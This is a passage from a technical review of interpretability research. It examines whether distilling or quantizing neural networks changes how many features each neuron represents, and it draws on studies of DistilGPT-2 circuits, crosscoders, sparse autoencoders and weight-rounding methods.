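The losses may be smaller than they look. The undistilled ResNet-34 scores 0.203 in this comparison but 0.228 in another in the same paper, a larger difference than the loss in the best settings. The students also started from fully trained weights and trained for 15 more epochs with a teacher. Without a control trained for 15 more epochs on the labels alone, it is unclear how much of the change came from the teacher.

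Czufarow and Babin conclude that the student's architecture limits how much fine detail it can inherit, and that convolutional students consistently lose some. But in their results, the detailed maps of EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional student, improved by about a third with each of three teachers. As with pruning, heat maps can't show whether individual neurons became more polysemantic.

### Distilled reasoning models

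A language model can also be "distilled" without becoming smaller. The best-known examples are the students of DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before it answers. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, using about 800,000 examples for the Qwen models. Each student has as many neurons after distillation as before. Testing whether distillation changed the number of features per neuron would require comparing a student with the Qwen or Llama model it came from, rather than with R1.

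*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied what further distillation does to one of these students, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores every token. The study used three teachers, one the same size as the student and two with 7 billion parameters.

The comparison used sparse crosscoders trained on activations from a middle layer of each model. A crosscoder resembles an SAE but has one list of features shared across several models, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. A feature whose vector is much longer in one model than in the others belongs mainly to that model.

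No feature belonged mainly to the distilled student. One teacher had 42 features of its own and another had 30, and the student acquired none of them. For between 98.2 and 99.6 percent of the student's frequently used features, the frequency of activation changed by less than 20 percent. The largest changes were often in features for words that direct the reasoning. With one teacher, a feature for "Wait" became active 35 percent less often, and a feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" became active 42 percent more often.

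Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of distillation changes how a student uses its features but doesn't add new ones. If so, there is little reason to expect it to change the number of features per neuron much. However, this evidence is indirect, because the crosscoders take the residual stream as input, not neuron activations. The result also may not apply to the original R1 students, because Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on solutions from a separate, stronger model did introduce new features, and DeepSeek trained its students in much the same way.

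### Students with half the layers

DistilGPT-2 has six layers and its teacher, GPT-2, has 12, but the layers are equally wide in both. Its developers initialized it with copies of every other layer of GPT-2 and then trained it to match GPT-2's outputs.

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested whether two known circuits in GPT-2 survived its distillation into DistilGPT-2. One circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom handed a ball to", where the right answer is Anna. GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8 percent of the time, but DistilGPT-2 did so only 35.2 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the student may favor the name that appears twice. They found no part of the student that performed the function of the teacher's most important attention heads, the components that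 move information between tokens.

The second circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1702 to the year 17" with a later year. Accuracy on this task fell only from 94.0 to 87.3 percent. An important head in the teacher's layer 9 has a counterpart in the student's layer 4 (counting from zero), and their attention patterns correlate at 0.945 on average. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation preserves circuits that fit into the student's depth, and that the student "actively" moved this circuit to an earlier layer.

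The head may never have moved. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, matched three heads of the same two models on another task, continuing a series of numbers:

| Role | Head in GPT-2 | Head in DistilGPT-2 | Loss when removed, GPT-2 | Loss when removed, DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the last token | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
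| Finds the number to continue from | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

The last pair is the same one that Faumi and Sumanathilaka found. In every pair, the two heads have the same number within their layers. With 12 heads per layer, this would happen by chance once in 1,728 times. The student's layers 2, 3 and 4 therefore probably started as copies of the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9, and these heads kept their roles during training. If so, the student inherited the surviving circuit, which would make it weak evidence about what a student learns from outputs alone. The student would also have started with copies of some heads from the circuit it lost, so a lack of layers may not fully explain the loss.

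Each loss in the table is the drop in the model's preference for the correct number over a wrong one. The losses are about twice as large in the student, as one would expect if half as many heads did the same work. But across three pairs of models, including Llama-3.1-8B and a student with half its layers, the average loss from removing a component was 2.6 to 4 times as large in the student. Haskins and Adams conclude that students rely on fewer components and have fewer backups.

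A student can have fewer backups without packing more features into each of its other neurons. But Haskins and Adams also found that one feed-forward layer in the student resembles two in the teacher, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, so the student may have merged them. If its layer took over all the features of both, it would have twice as many features per neuron as they did, even though it is no narrower. The comparison used only the three main directions of variation in each layer, on a single task, so it can't show whether this happened.

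Depth also makes it harder to tell which features survived, because researchers have to decide which layers to compare. Faumi and Sumanathilaka applied SAEs trained on GPT-2 to both models and correlated each SAE feature's activations. They call the average correlation "feature survival", although it is not a share of surviving features:

| Layer of DistilGPT-2 | Same layer number in GPT-2 | Similar relative depth in GPT-2 |
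|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.339 (layer 0) | 0.000 (layer 1) |
| 3 | 0.169 (layer 3) | 0.527 (layer 6) |
| 5 | 0.086 (layer 5) | 0.529 (layer 11) |

The student's last layer seems to have lost nearly everything when compared with the teacher's layer 5, but not when compared with the teacher's last layer. The second comparison makes more sense because the student has to finish its prediction by its last layer. The student's layer 3 may be better compared with the teacher's layer 7, since it was probably initialized from that layer.

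### What theory predicts for narrower layers

Suppose a teacher has one layer of ten neurons, each representing its own feature, and a student has only four neurons. The student could copy four of the teacher's neurons and drop the rest, or its neurons could represent averages of several teacher neurons.

*Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this choice for a simple kind of network. Among solutions that combine copying and averaging, the best one has all but one of the student's neurons each copy a different teacher neuron, while the last student neuron averages the remaining teacher neurons. In the example, three neurons would have one feature each and the fourth would have seven. The average would be 2.5 features per neuron, as the packing argument predicts, but three of the four neurons would be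 monosemantic.

In their experiments, training led either to this solution or to one in which each student neuron approximately copied a different teacher neuron. A student that copies loses six of the ten features, and the average stays at one. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, which make nearly every teacher neuron respond at once. This resembles the toy model of Elhage and colleagues when features are common, where sharing neurons causes too much interference to be worthwhile. Real features are usually rare, which should favor more sharing.

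Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, include rarity in their theory. They propose that a layer with d dimensions can represent at most d · g(α) features, where α is the feature sparsity and

g(α) = 1 / [(1 − α) · ln(1/(1 − α))]

They trained an SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-410M, a small language model with a width of 1,024. It had 28,665 features in use, and about 218 of them were active on an average token. This gives a feature sparsity of 0.992 and a limit of about 27 features per dimension. A student should keep the most important features up to that limit and drop the rest. The researchers then distilled the model into five students that differed only in width:

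| Width of the student | Features it should keep | Features per dimension | Measured distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 27 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 27 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 27 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 27 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 27 | 0.586 |

The theory assumes that even the teacher already represents as many features as it can, so narrower students lose features instead of packing them more tightly. If the number of neurons shrinks along with the width, and each feature still affects the same number of neurons, the number of features per neuron should stay the same.

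The experiment offers only weak support for this. Sarkar and Deka measured the students' losses, not their features. Narrower students would also do worse if they kept every feature but with more interference. The student as wide as the teacher still had a loss of 0.586, so a large part of the loss is unrelated to width.

The limit also depends on the SAE. If F features are in use and L₀ of them are active on an average token, then 1 − α = L₀/F, and the width needed to represent all of them simplifies to

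L₀ · ln(F/L₀)

For Pythia, the required width is 218 · ln(28,665/218) ≈ 1,065, just above the model's real width. But L₀, here 218, depends partly on how strongly researchers penalize the SAE for using many features at once. If the SAE had used half as many at a time, the required width would have been about 610, and the teacher would have appeared to be much wider than necessary.

Sarkar and Deka also tested whether simple classifiers could recognize six broad properties, such as French or legal text, from the students' activations. Even in the narrowest student, accuracy changed by only 1.3 percentage points on average. They suggest that hundreds of features support each broad property, so a student can lose most of them and still represent it. Testing only broad properties would therefore miss most of the losses the theory predicts.

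### A teacher with nearly monosemantic neurons

Counting how many features each of a student's neurons represents is easier when the teacher's neurons mostly represent one feature each. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built such a teacher in *Sparse Transformer* by training a small language model on children's stories. Each of its feed-forward layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest can be active on any token.

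They then distilled one of these layers into a student layer with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active. The student learned to produce the same output from the same input, with an error of about 8 percent of the variance. For each student neuron, they measured the average activity of every teacher neuron when the student neuron was active, and scaled these averages to add up to 1. They then repeated the process with the student and teacher swapped.

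About 20 student neurons accounted for 80 percent of the total for each teacher neuron, and about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80 percent for each student neuron. These numbers are roughly consistent, because 8,192 teacher neurons with 20 student neurons each, divided among 1,024 student neurons, gives 160 teacher neurons per student neuron. One student neuron mixed teacher neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon" and promote quite different continuations.

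This is a clear example of polysemanticity, but 150 is probably an overestimate of the features per neuron. Eight teacher neurons are active at a time, so even a student neuron that copied one of them perfectly would be active alongside seven others. If all eight were equally active, the copied neuron would account for only an eighth of the total. The neurons needed to reach 80 percent would then include many that happened to be active on the same tokens.

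The weights provide some further evidence that the student's neurons combine the weights of several teacher neurons. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the teacher neurons' weights, giving more influence to those that were more active alongside it. This average had a typical cosine similarity of 0.60 with the student neuron's actual weights, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. However, a student neuron that copied just one teacher neuron could also do better than the shuffled pairs.

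Distillation changed two things at once, since the student was narrower and also lost the limit of eight active neurons. A student with 8,192 neurons and no limit would separate the two effects, but the researchers didn't train one. They did train complete models of different widths without distillation and score how interpretable their neurons were. In this test, one language model describes a neuron and then uses the description to predict which texts activate it, so 0.5 is the score for guessing:

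| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At most eight active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| No limit | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| No limit | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| No limit | 256 | 0.565 |

Removing the limit lowered the score by 0.199 with no change in width. Reducing the width to 1,024 lowered it by another 0.062, and the confidence intervals for those two models overlap. If the same is true of distillation, most of the student's polysemanticity comes from allowing many neurons to be active at once, and only a small part from having fewer neurons.

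### Teacher neurons that a narrow student copies or combines

In an appendix to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) distilled a feed-forward layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B into four students of the same design, varying only their width. The teacher layer has 10,240 neurons, and the students have 10,240, 5,120, 2,560 and 1,280. All four learned to reproduce the teacher layer's outputs on ordinary text. The paper is mainly about transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for a feed-forward layer that learn to predict its output from its input.

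A neuron in these layers has an input direction, to which it responds, and an output direction, which it adds to the residual stream. The researchers count a teacher neuron as copied if a single student neuron matches it in both directions, with cosine similarities above 0.7. The third column in this table follows from the second and gives the largest share of the student's neurons that could be copies:

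| Neurons in the student | Teacher neurons copied | Student neurons that are copies, at most | Variance the student fails to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 73% | 2.3% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 56% | – |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% | – |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 7% | 15.2% |

Even the student as wide as the teacher failed to copy more than a quarter of the teacher's neurons, and a shortage of neurons can't explain that. Without this control, all the missing copies in the narrower students might have looked like an effect of compression.

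As the student gets narrower, the share of its neurons that copy a teacher neuron falls from 73 percent to at most 7 percent, so a narrow student does not simply copy as many important neurons as it can. The narrowest student still reproduces about 85 percent of the variance in the teacher's output, so neurons that are not copies must produce most of that output. In the solutions of Şimşek and colleagues, by contrast, nearly every student neuron is a copy.

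Students tended to copy the neurons with the largest average squared activation. A randomly chosen copied neuron has a larger value than a randomly chosen uncopied one 73 percent of the time in the widest student and 94 percent in the narrowest. As in the theory of Scherlis and colleagues, importance more strongly determines what is represented separately when there is less room.

To look for teacher neurons that survive only as combinations, Shabalin and Piotrowski ignore the student's individual neurons and examine the layer's total output. For each teacher neuron, they divide tokens into those on which it is among the 32 most active neurons in the teacher's layer, and all the others. They then measure how strongly the layer's output points in that neuron's output direction, and calculate

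separation = (average on top-32 tokens − average on other tokens) / standard deviation

A teacher neuron counts as represented if the student preserves at least 70 percent of its separation. For example, if the teacher's output averages 5 on the top-32 tokens and 1 on the others, with a standard deviation of 2, the separation is 2. The student then needs a separation of at least 1.4, but it doesn't matter which of its neurons produce it.

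In the student with 2,560 neurons, 9 percent of the teacher's neurons had a matching student neuron, and another 7 percent had no match but were still represented. (The 9 percent is higher than the 6.3 percent in the table because the researchers used a looser threshold for a match here.) Combinations of student neurons therefore represent almost as many teacher neurons as single matching neurons do. The researchers describe this as superposition, and it is the closest thing to direct evidence that a narrow student packs its teacher's neurons into combinations of its own.

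This result doesn't confirm the packing argument, because 84 percent of the teacher's neurons failed the test. The student has 2,560 neurons, a quarter as many as the teacher, and represents only about 1,640 of the teacher's neurons. Whether the average student neuron helps represent more than one teacher neuron depends on how many student neurons each combination uses, which the researchers don't report. If every copy uses one neuron and every combination uses two, the average is about 0.9 teacher neurons per student neuron. If every combination uses four, it is about 1.5. The teacher's neurons are also polysemantic, so even an exact count of them would not be a count of features.

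The evidence that these teacher neurons survive as combinations is also less clear than the percentages suggest. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a weighted sum of student neurons could predict each teacher neuron's activation. The median share of variance predicted was 0.86 for teacher neurons with a match and 0.62 for those represented only by combinations, but it was still 0.53 for similar neurons that met neither criterion. As the researchers acknowledge, this test doesn't separate the groups well, so it is hard to distinguish neurons that survive in combination from those that are lost.

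In one combination traced in detail, teacher neuron 4300 responds to opening parentheses in asides, and no student neuron matches it closely. The student does have a neuron for parentheses before citations, but its output has a negative component along neuron 4300's output direction. Most of the separation comes from neurons for other punctuation and for digits, and a neuron for dashes could produce the separation on its own.

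Dashes often introduce asides too, and neuron 4300 in the teacher seems to respond to them. It was among the teacher's top 32 neurons on 87 of the 100 tokens that most activated the student's dash neuron. The dash neuron may therefore have taken over part of neuron 4300's function, which by itself would make it more specialized than neuron 4300. But it also helps separate several other teacher neurons. In this one case, a teacher neuron's function has spread over several student neurons, and at least one of those also performs functions of other teacher neurons.

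## Lowering numerical precision

Quantization keeps every neuron, so the packing argument does not apply, but rounding the weights can still change how many features each neuron represents.

### Rounding one neuron

The simplest method is round-to-nearest quantization. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, calculates each rounded weight ŵ from the original weight w and the number of bits b:

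ŵ = s · clip(round(w/s), −2ᵇ⁻¹, 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

s = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

The scale s is the step between neighboring points on the grid. In Duan's version, each neuron's largest weight sets the step for all its weights. "Clip" keeps the result within the grid, but it has no effect here because the largest weight always fits.

Suppose a neuron has the weights 1.00, 0.40, 0.06 and 0.05, and each input carries one feature. At 4 bits the highest grid point is number 7, so the step is 1/7, or about 0.143. Dividing the weights by the step gives 7, 2.8, 0.42 and 0.35, which round to 7, 3, 0 and 0. The two small weights disappear. At 8 bits the step is 1/127, or about 0.008, and all four weights survive:

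| Bits | Step | Rounded weights | Sum divided by largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1.00, 0.40, 0.06, 0.05 | 1.51 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 1.00, 0.40, 0.06, 0.05 | 1.51 |
| 6 | 0.032 | 1.00, 0.39, 0.06, 0.06 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.143 | 1.00, 0.43, 0, 0 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 1.00, 0.33, 0, 0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

Rounding sets a weight to zero if its magnitude is less than half a quantization step, which is about 7 percent of the neuron's largest weight at 4 bits but only 0.4 percent at 8 bits. Coarse rounding therefore acts partly as magnitude pruning and can remove a neuron's weak secondary responses. *Exploiting Weight Redundancy in CNNs* (2020) points out the similarity between pruning and rounding, which both replace an exact value with a nearby approximation.

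Unlike pruning, rounding also changes the weights it doesn't set to zero, such as the 0.40 that becomes 0.43. These rounding errors add noise to the neuron's response. Without clipping, each error is at most half a step, and each additional bit roughly halves that limit (*When Bits Break Recourse*, 2026).

This neuron gains no features at any precision, but a different scale can change that. *Pruning vs Quantization* (2023) divides the total error into rounding error and clipping error, and a developer can accept some clipping in exchange for finer steps. If the 4-bit grid ends at 0.5 instead of 1, the weights become 0.50, 0.43, 0.07 and 0.07. The neuron is then more polysemantic by the last measure in the table, which rises from 1.51 to 2.14 because clipping has halved the neuron's main response.

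### Neurons with thousands of inputs

The example exaggerates the effect of losing small weights. In a language model, a feed-forward neuron takes its inputs from the residual stream, where a feature usually spreads over many coordinates. The neuron's secondary response therefore depends on many weights and can survive the loss of the smallest ones.

Duan's measurements give a rough estimate of how much rounding changes such a neuron. The cosine similarity between original and rounded weights, averaged over the weight matrices of Gemma 2 2B, was 0.9805 at 4 bits and 0.9990 at 6 bits. The rounding error vector is therefore about 20 percent as long as the weight vector at 4 bits and 4.5 percent at 6 bits.

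If this error points in a random direction, very little of it lies along any one feature. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so at 4 bits the error along one feature's direction is typically 0.2/√2304, or about 0.004 times the length of the neuron's weight vector. A feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with that vector produces a response of 0.3 on the same scale, so rounding would change the response by only about 1 percent. Rounding would almost never create a response of similar size to a feature the neuron had ignored.

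This estimate covers one neuron whose inputs stay the same. In a quantized model, errors from all earlier layers also change the inputs, so measurements on whole models are still necessary.

### SAE features in two quantized models

Duan tested two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. For each, Duan applied a frozen SAE, trained on the original model, to the residual streams of the original and quantized versions as they processed the same text. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9, "degraded" if the correlation was from 0.5 to 0.9, and "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

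| Bits | Pythia: survived | Pythia: change in perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Rounding to 6 bits mostly degraded features rather than destroying them. In Gemma, it degraded nearly half of the features but damaged none. The share of features counted as surviving depends heavily on the threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, it would be 80.1 percent with a threshold of 0.8 and 44.4 percent with 0.95.

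Depth made an even larger difference. At 6 bits, 99.95 percent of features survived in Pythia's layer 2, compared with 62.4 percent in layer 4. Each layer has its own SAE, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but such a large drop is consistent with errors building up from layer to layer.

Duan mainly concludes that perplexity can fail to reflect damage to features. At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text better than the original model did, although 18.7 percent of its features had degraded. At 6 bits, perplexity rose by 4.0 percent when Duan divided the text into separate blocks but fell by 3.5 percent with a sliding window, which lets the model see more of the preceding text.

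The Gemma results may partly reflect a problem with the perplexity measurements. The original model's perplexity was 458.5 with separate blocks and 46.4 with the sliding window. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports 8.73 for the same model on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. Sathyanarayanan and Xu placed a beginning-of-text token at the start of every window, but Duan doesn't mention doing this. Gemma models predict text poorly without the token, so omitting it could explain the gap.

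If the original model was predicting badly, a slight improvement after rounding doesn't show that a working model could lose half its features unnoticed. In Pythia, perplexity rose at every step as more features degraded.

### Strong features survive

The best single predictor of survival was a feature's peak activation in the original model. Among the quarter of features with the lowest peaks, 13 percent survived 6-bit rounding in Pythia and 5 percent in Gemma. Among the quarter with the highest peaks, 96 and 92 percent survived. A formula that combined four statistics from the original model predicted survival even better, with an AUC of 0.92 in Pythia and 0.97 in Gemma. (An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

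Duan's explanation is that each feature competes with the noise that rounding adds. If the noise is independent of the feature, the correlation is

c = 1 / √(1 + noise variance / feature variance)

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A feature whose activations have a standard deviation of 2 then has a correlation of 0.97 and survives. One with a standard deviation of 0.8 has a correlation of 0.85 and counts as degraded.

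Rare features also survived better when the other statistics were held constant, but this may be the same effect. One of those statistics is a feature's average activation over all the text. If two features have the same average but one occurs a tenth as often, the rarer feature must activate ten times as strongly when it occurs.

Even without this adjustment, the features that were active most often failed most often. Borobia and colleagues found the same pattern in pruned models, but the shared starting weights of their SAEs might have produced it. Duan used a single frozen SAE, which rules out that explanation here and gives their finding some support. But Duan considered only features active on more than 0.1 percent of tokens. This excluded the rarest features, which made up more than half of the SAE's features in Gemma and more than four-fifths in Pythia.

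### The same features fail under pruning

Duan also used magnitude pruning to remove 17.5 percent of the weights in Pythia and 16.25 percent in Gemma, amounts chosen to raise perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features that failed under both methods divided by the number that failed under at least one, was 0.86 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma. When Duan ranked features by how much their correlation had fallen, the rankings for the two methods had a correlation of 0.98 in both models.

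If pruning and rounding had damaged features independently, the overlaps would have been about 0.24 and 0.37. Gemma's overlap of 0.79 is close to the highest possible value, because pruning made 61.4 percent of features fail and rounding only 48.7 percent. Nearly every feature that failed after rounding must therefore also have failed after pruning.

Both methods eliminate the smallest weights, but rounding seems to eliminate too few for this to be a good explanation. Duan does not report how many weights became zero, but the number can be estimated from the average rounding error, which was 4.9 percent of the average weight size at 6 bits in Gemma. Rounding errors average a quarter of a step, and weights smaller than half a step, or about 9.7 percent of the average size, round to zero. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 6 percent of them are this small, far fewer than the 16 percent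 that pruning removed. They would also account for only about 6 percent of the total squared rounding error, with the rest coming from weights that changed but did not become zero.

A better explanation is that the two methods disturb the model by about the same amount. The cosine similarity above implies that 6-bit rounding causes a squared error of about 0.2 percent of the squared weights. If the weights follow a bell curve, removing the smallest 16.25 percent of them causes a squared error of about 0.23 percent. The weakest features would then fail under either method, regardless of which weights it changed.

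Sathyanarayanan and Xu found something similar when they rounded activations instead of weights. With 4-bit activations, Llama-3.2-3B lost 227 of the 777 factual questions it had previously answered correctly. It lost a similar number, 242, when they kept the size of every rounding error but randomized its sign, so that the errors no longer followed the pattern that rounding produces.

Adding random noise to the weights, of the same size as the rounding error, would test this directly for SAE features. If the same features failed as under quantization, the loss of small weights would have no special role at 6 bits. It could matter more at 4 bits, where by the same estimate about 27 percent of the weights become zero.

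### Blurred features and new meanings

A lower correlation does not show that any neuron has gained a meaning. Suppose one neuron responds only to cats and another only to cars, and each adds its own direction to the residual stream. Rounding the cat neuron's output weights may tilt its direction toward the car direction, so that the SAE's car feature now measures "cars plus half of cats". If the cat and car signals are independent and have equal variance, the feature's correlation with the original is 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.89. The car feature counts as degraded, although each neuron still has only one meaning.

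A blurred feature may also remain useful. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) tested steering maps, which shift a model's activations to make its text less toxic. Maps fitted to the original model removed 88 to 92 percent of the toxicity in its 8-bit and 4-bit versions, as did maps refitted to each version.

Other abilities may depend on many features being accurate at once. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small language models can still write rare words after aggressive quantization but can no longer define them. The paper suggests that a model can retrieve a single imprecise feature but cannot combine many of them into a precise meaning. It did not examine the models' internal representations, so this explanation remains untested.

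### Dead, salient and redundant neurons

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared feed-forward neurons in 16-bit models with those in 8-bit and 4-bit versions. They measured the neurons after the activation function in the first, middle and last layers.

They began by counting dead neurons, whose activations stay near zero. In the first layer of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, 21.51 percent of neurons were dead at 16 bits, 21.52 percent at 8 bits and 21.46 percent at 4 bits. In Meta's OPT-6.7B, the figures were 23.35, 23.45 and 23.43 percent. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen 2.5 models had almost no dead neurons at any precision. A large increase in dead neurons would have lowered the average number of features per neuron, but there was no such increase in the layers they tested.

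Next, Singh and Sajjad counted salient neurons, those that contribute heavily to a prediction. A neuron qualified if, on at least one of a set of yes-or-no questions, its estimated contribution was more than 80 percent of the largest in its layer:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
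| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

The researchers suggest that small models use more neurons to compensate for rounding noise, while larger models lose some of their richer, more distributed representations. But the number of salient neurons is a poor measure of polysemanticity. It could rise because each neuron matters for fewer questions, or because the neurons' contributions within a layer have become more alike.

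In Phi-2 and Qwen 2.5 3B, the 8-bit version also differed more from the original than the 4-bit version did. This would be odd if lower precision caused the difference. However, the two versions use different quantization methods, and the 8-bit method rounds activations as well as weights, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of precision.

Singh and Sajjad also expected rounding to make more neurons redundant, because different values can round to the same one. They counted pairs of neurons whose activations had a correlation above 0.8 in absolute value. In Llama-2-7B, the number rose from 21,644 at 16 bits to 24,124 at 8 bits and 23,315 at 4 bits. In Phi-2, it fell from 907,352 at 16 bits to 748,867 at 8 bits and 781,583 at 4 bits.

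Counting pairs exaggerates such changes. A group of 1,348 neurons, all correlated with one another, contains about 908,000 pairs, while a group of 1,251 contains about 782,000. If Phi-2 had one such group, the 14 percent fall in pairs at 4 bits could come from 7 percent of the group's neurons leaving it. Less duplication would mean fewer features per neuron if the network kept the same features, but nobody has checked whether it did.

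*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether neurons keep their meanings. It compares the most active 1 percent of neurons in the original and quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B when they are given incomplete factual sentences, such as "The capital of [country] is". At 4 bits, the top neurons were mostly the same, even for facts that the quantized model got wrong. At 2 bits, only about 18 percent of them were the same (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.1).

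Each neuron in this model also has a gate, whose input largely determines whether the neuron is active. At 2 bits, more than 30 percent of the gate inputs changed sign, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, so many neurons must respond to different inputs than before. But the 2-bit model could no longer recall any of the facts, so its neurons probably did not acquire a coherent new set of features.

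The 4-bit results are the best evidence that ordinary quantization leaves neurons' main responses in place. They can't show whether neurons lost or gained weaker responses, because those would often fall outside the top 1 percent.

### GPTQ, AWQ and finer scales

Zhou and colleagues used GPTQ, whereas Duan used simple rounding. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence, adjusting those not yet rounded to keep the layer's outputs on sample text as close as possible to the original outputs.

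In the example neuron, suppose the inputs with weights 0.06 and 0.05 are always active together and equally strong. Simple 4-bit rounding rounds both weights to zero. GPTQ could round the 0.05 to zero and add it to the other weight, giving 0.11, which then rounds to 0.143. The neuron keeps its secondary response, which becomes slightly stronger. But on unusual text where only one of the inputs is active, the neuron would respond too strongly or not at all.

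AWQ, another common method, protects the weights on inputs that tend to be large. It multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and divides the inputs by the same factor to compensate. If AWQ doubles the 0.06 to 0.12, the weight rounds to 0.143 instead of zero. Because the input is halved, the rounded weight then acts like a weight of 0.071.

Many quantizers also give each small block of weights its own scale. Zhou and colleagues used blocks of 128 weights. If the two small weights in the example were in their own block, the step at 4 bits would be 0.06/7, or about 0.009, and neither would round to zero. Duan used one scale for all of a neuron's weights, so a single large weight could cause many small ones to round to zero.

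These refinements make a large difference to performance. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that 4-bit quantization raised the perplexity of Pythia-1.4B from 19.7 to only 20.1 with GPTQ and 20.5 with AWQ, whereas Duan's 4-bit rounding raised the perplexity of Pythia-70M nearly fivefold. The comparison is rough because the smaller model may be more sensitive to quantization, but a careful 4-bit method would probably preserve more than 12 to 15 percent of SAE features.

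Developers can also leave the most important weights unrounded. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) keeps the small share of weights most important to a task at 16 bits. This nearly doubled scores on a test of math word problems at 2 bits. Like pruning for one meaning of a neuron, it could preserve the responses that the task needs and lose others.

### When activations are rounded too

Some systems also round the activations, which can remove weak responses far more thoroughly. The largest activation on each token usually sets the step size. If that activation is 10, a 4-bit grid has steps of about 1.43, so any activation below 0.71 rounds to zero and has no effect on the next layer.

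Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that in several language models, between 93 and 98 percent of the values that feed-forward neurons pass on became zero at 4-bit precision. These values had accounted for 19 to 31 percent of the total squared activation. Each neuron would have far fewer features if only its strongest responses, the ones that stayed nonzero, were counted.

But the models stopped working, with perplexity rising to 142 in Llama-3.2-3B and 35,162 in Qwen3-1.7B. Deleting the small values, without any other rounding error, reproduced the entire performance loss on a test of recalling information from the text. A model can depend on thousands of weak responses together, even though each may matter little by itself.

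Developers avoid this problem by rotating the activations before rounding and reversing the rotation afterwards. Each rounded value is then a mixture of many neurons' activations, so a few very active neurons no longer determine the rounding step for the rest. After rotation, only 19 to 22 percent of the values rounded to zero, and they carried 0.5 percent of the total squared activation. The remaining error resembles noise spread over all the neurons, so it is less likely to remove one neuron's secondary responses.

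### Training at low precision

All of these measurements come from models that developers rounded after training, when the features had already formed. Quantization-aware training can move features to other neurons, strengthen weak connections or drop features that the network can no longer represent accurately. The sparse-weight experiments suggest that the timing of compression matters, because training with sparse weights led to smaller circuits and pruning a finished model did not.

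Very low precision strongly limits what a neuron can do. In a ternary network, every weight is −s, 0 or s. If each input carries one feature, a neuron must respond equally strongly to all the features it keeps. The example neuron, with weights of 1.00 and 0.40 for its main features, would have to weight both equally or drop the second. To preserve the ratio of 5 to 2, the previous layer would have to supply the first feature through five inputs and the second through two. Each feature would then use more neurons, which would raise the number of features per neuron unless the network dropped some features.

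A binary network has only the weights −s and s, so no connection can be zero. With one feature per input, every neuron would respond equally to every feature. A feature can have no effect on a neuron only if it arrives through several inputs whose effects cancel out. Binary weights should therefore favor features spread over many neurons, while ternary weights can be zero, which allows a neuron to have few connections.

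No study appears to have tested these predictions by counting features per neuron in networks trained with 4-bit, ternary or binary weights, but the literature on low-precision training is large, so one may exist. Kimi K3 is an intermediate case because pretraining had probably formed most of its features before rounding began.

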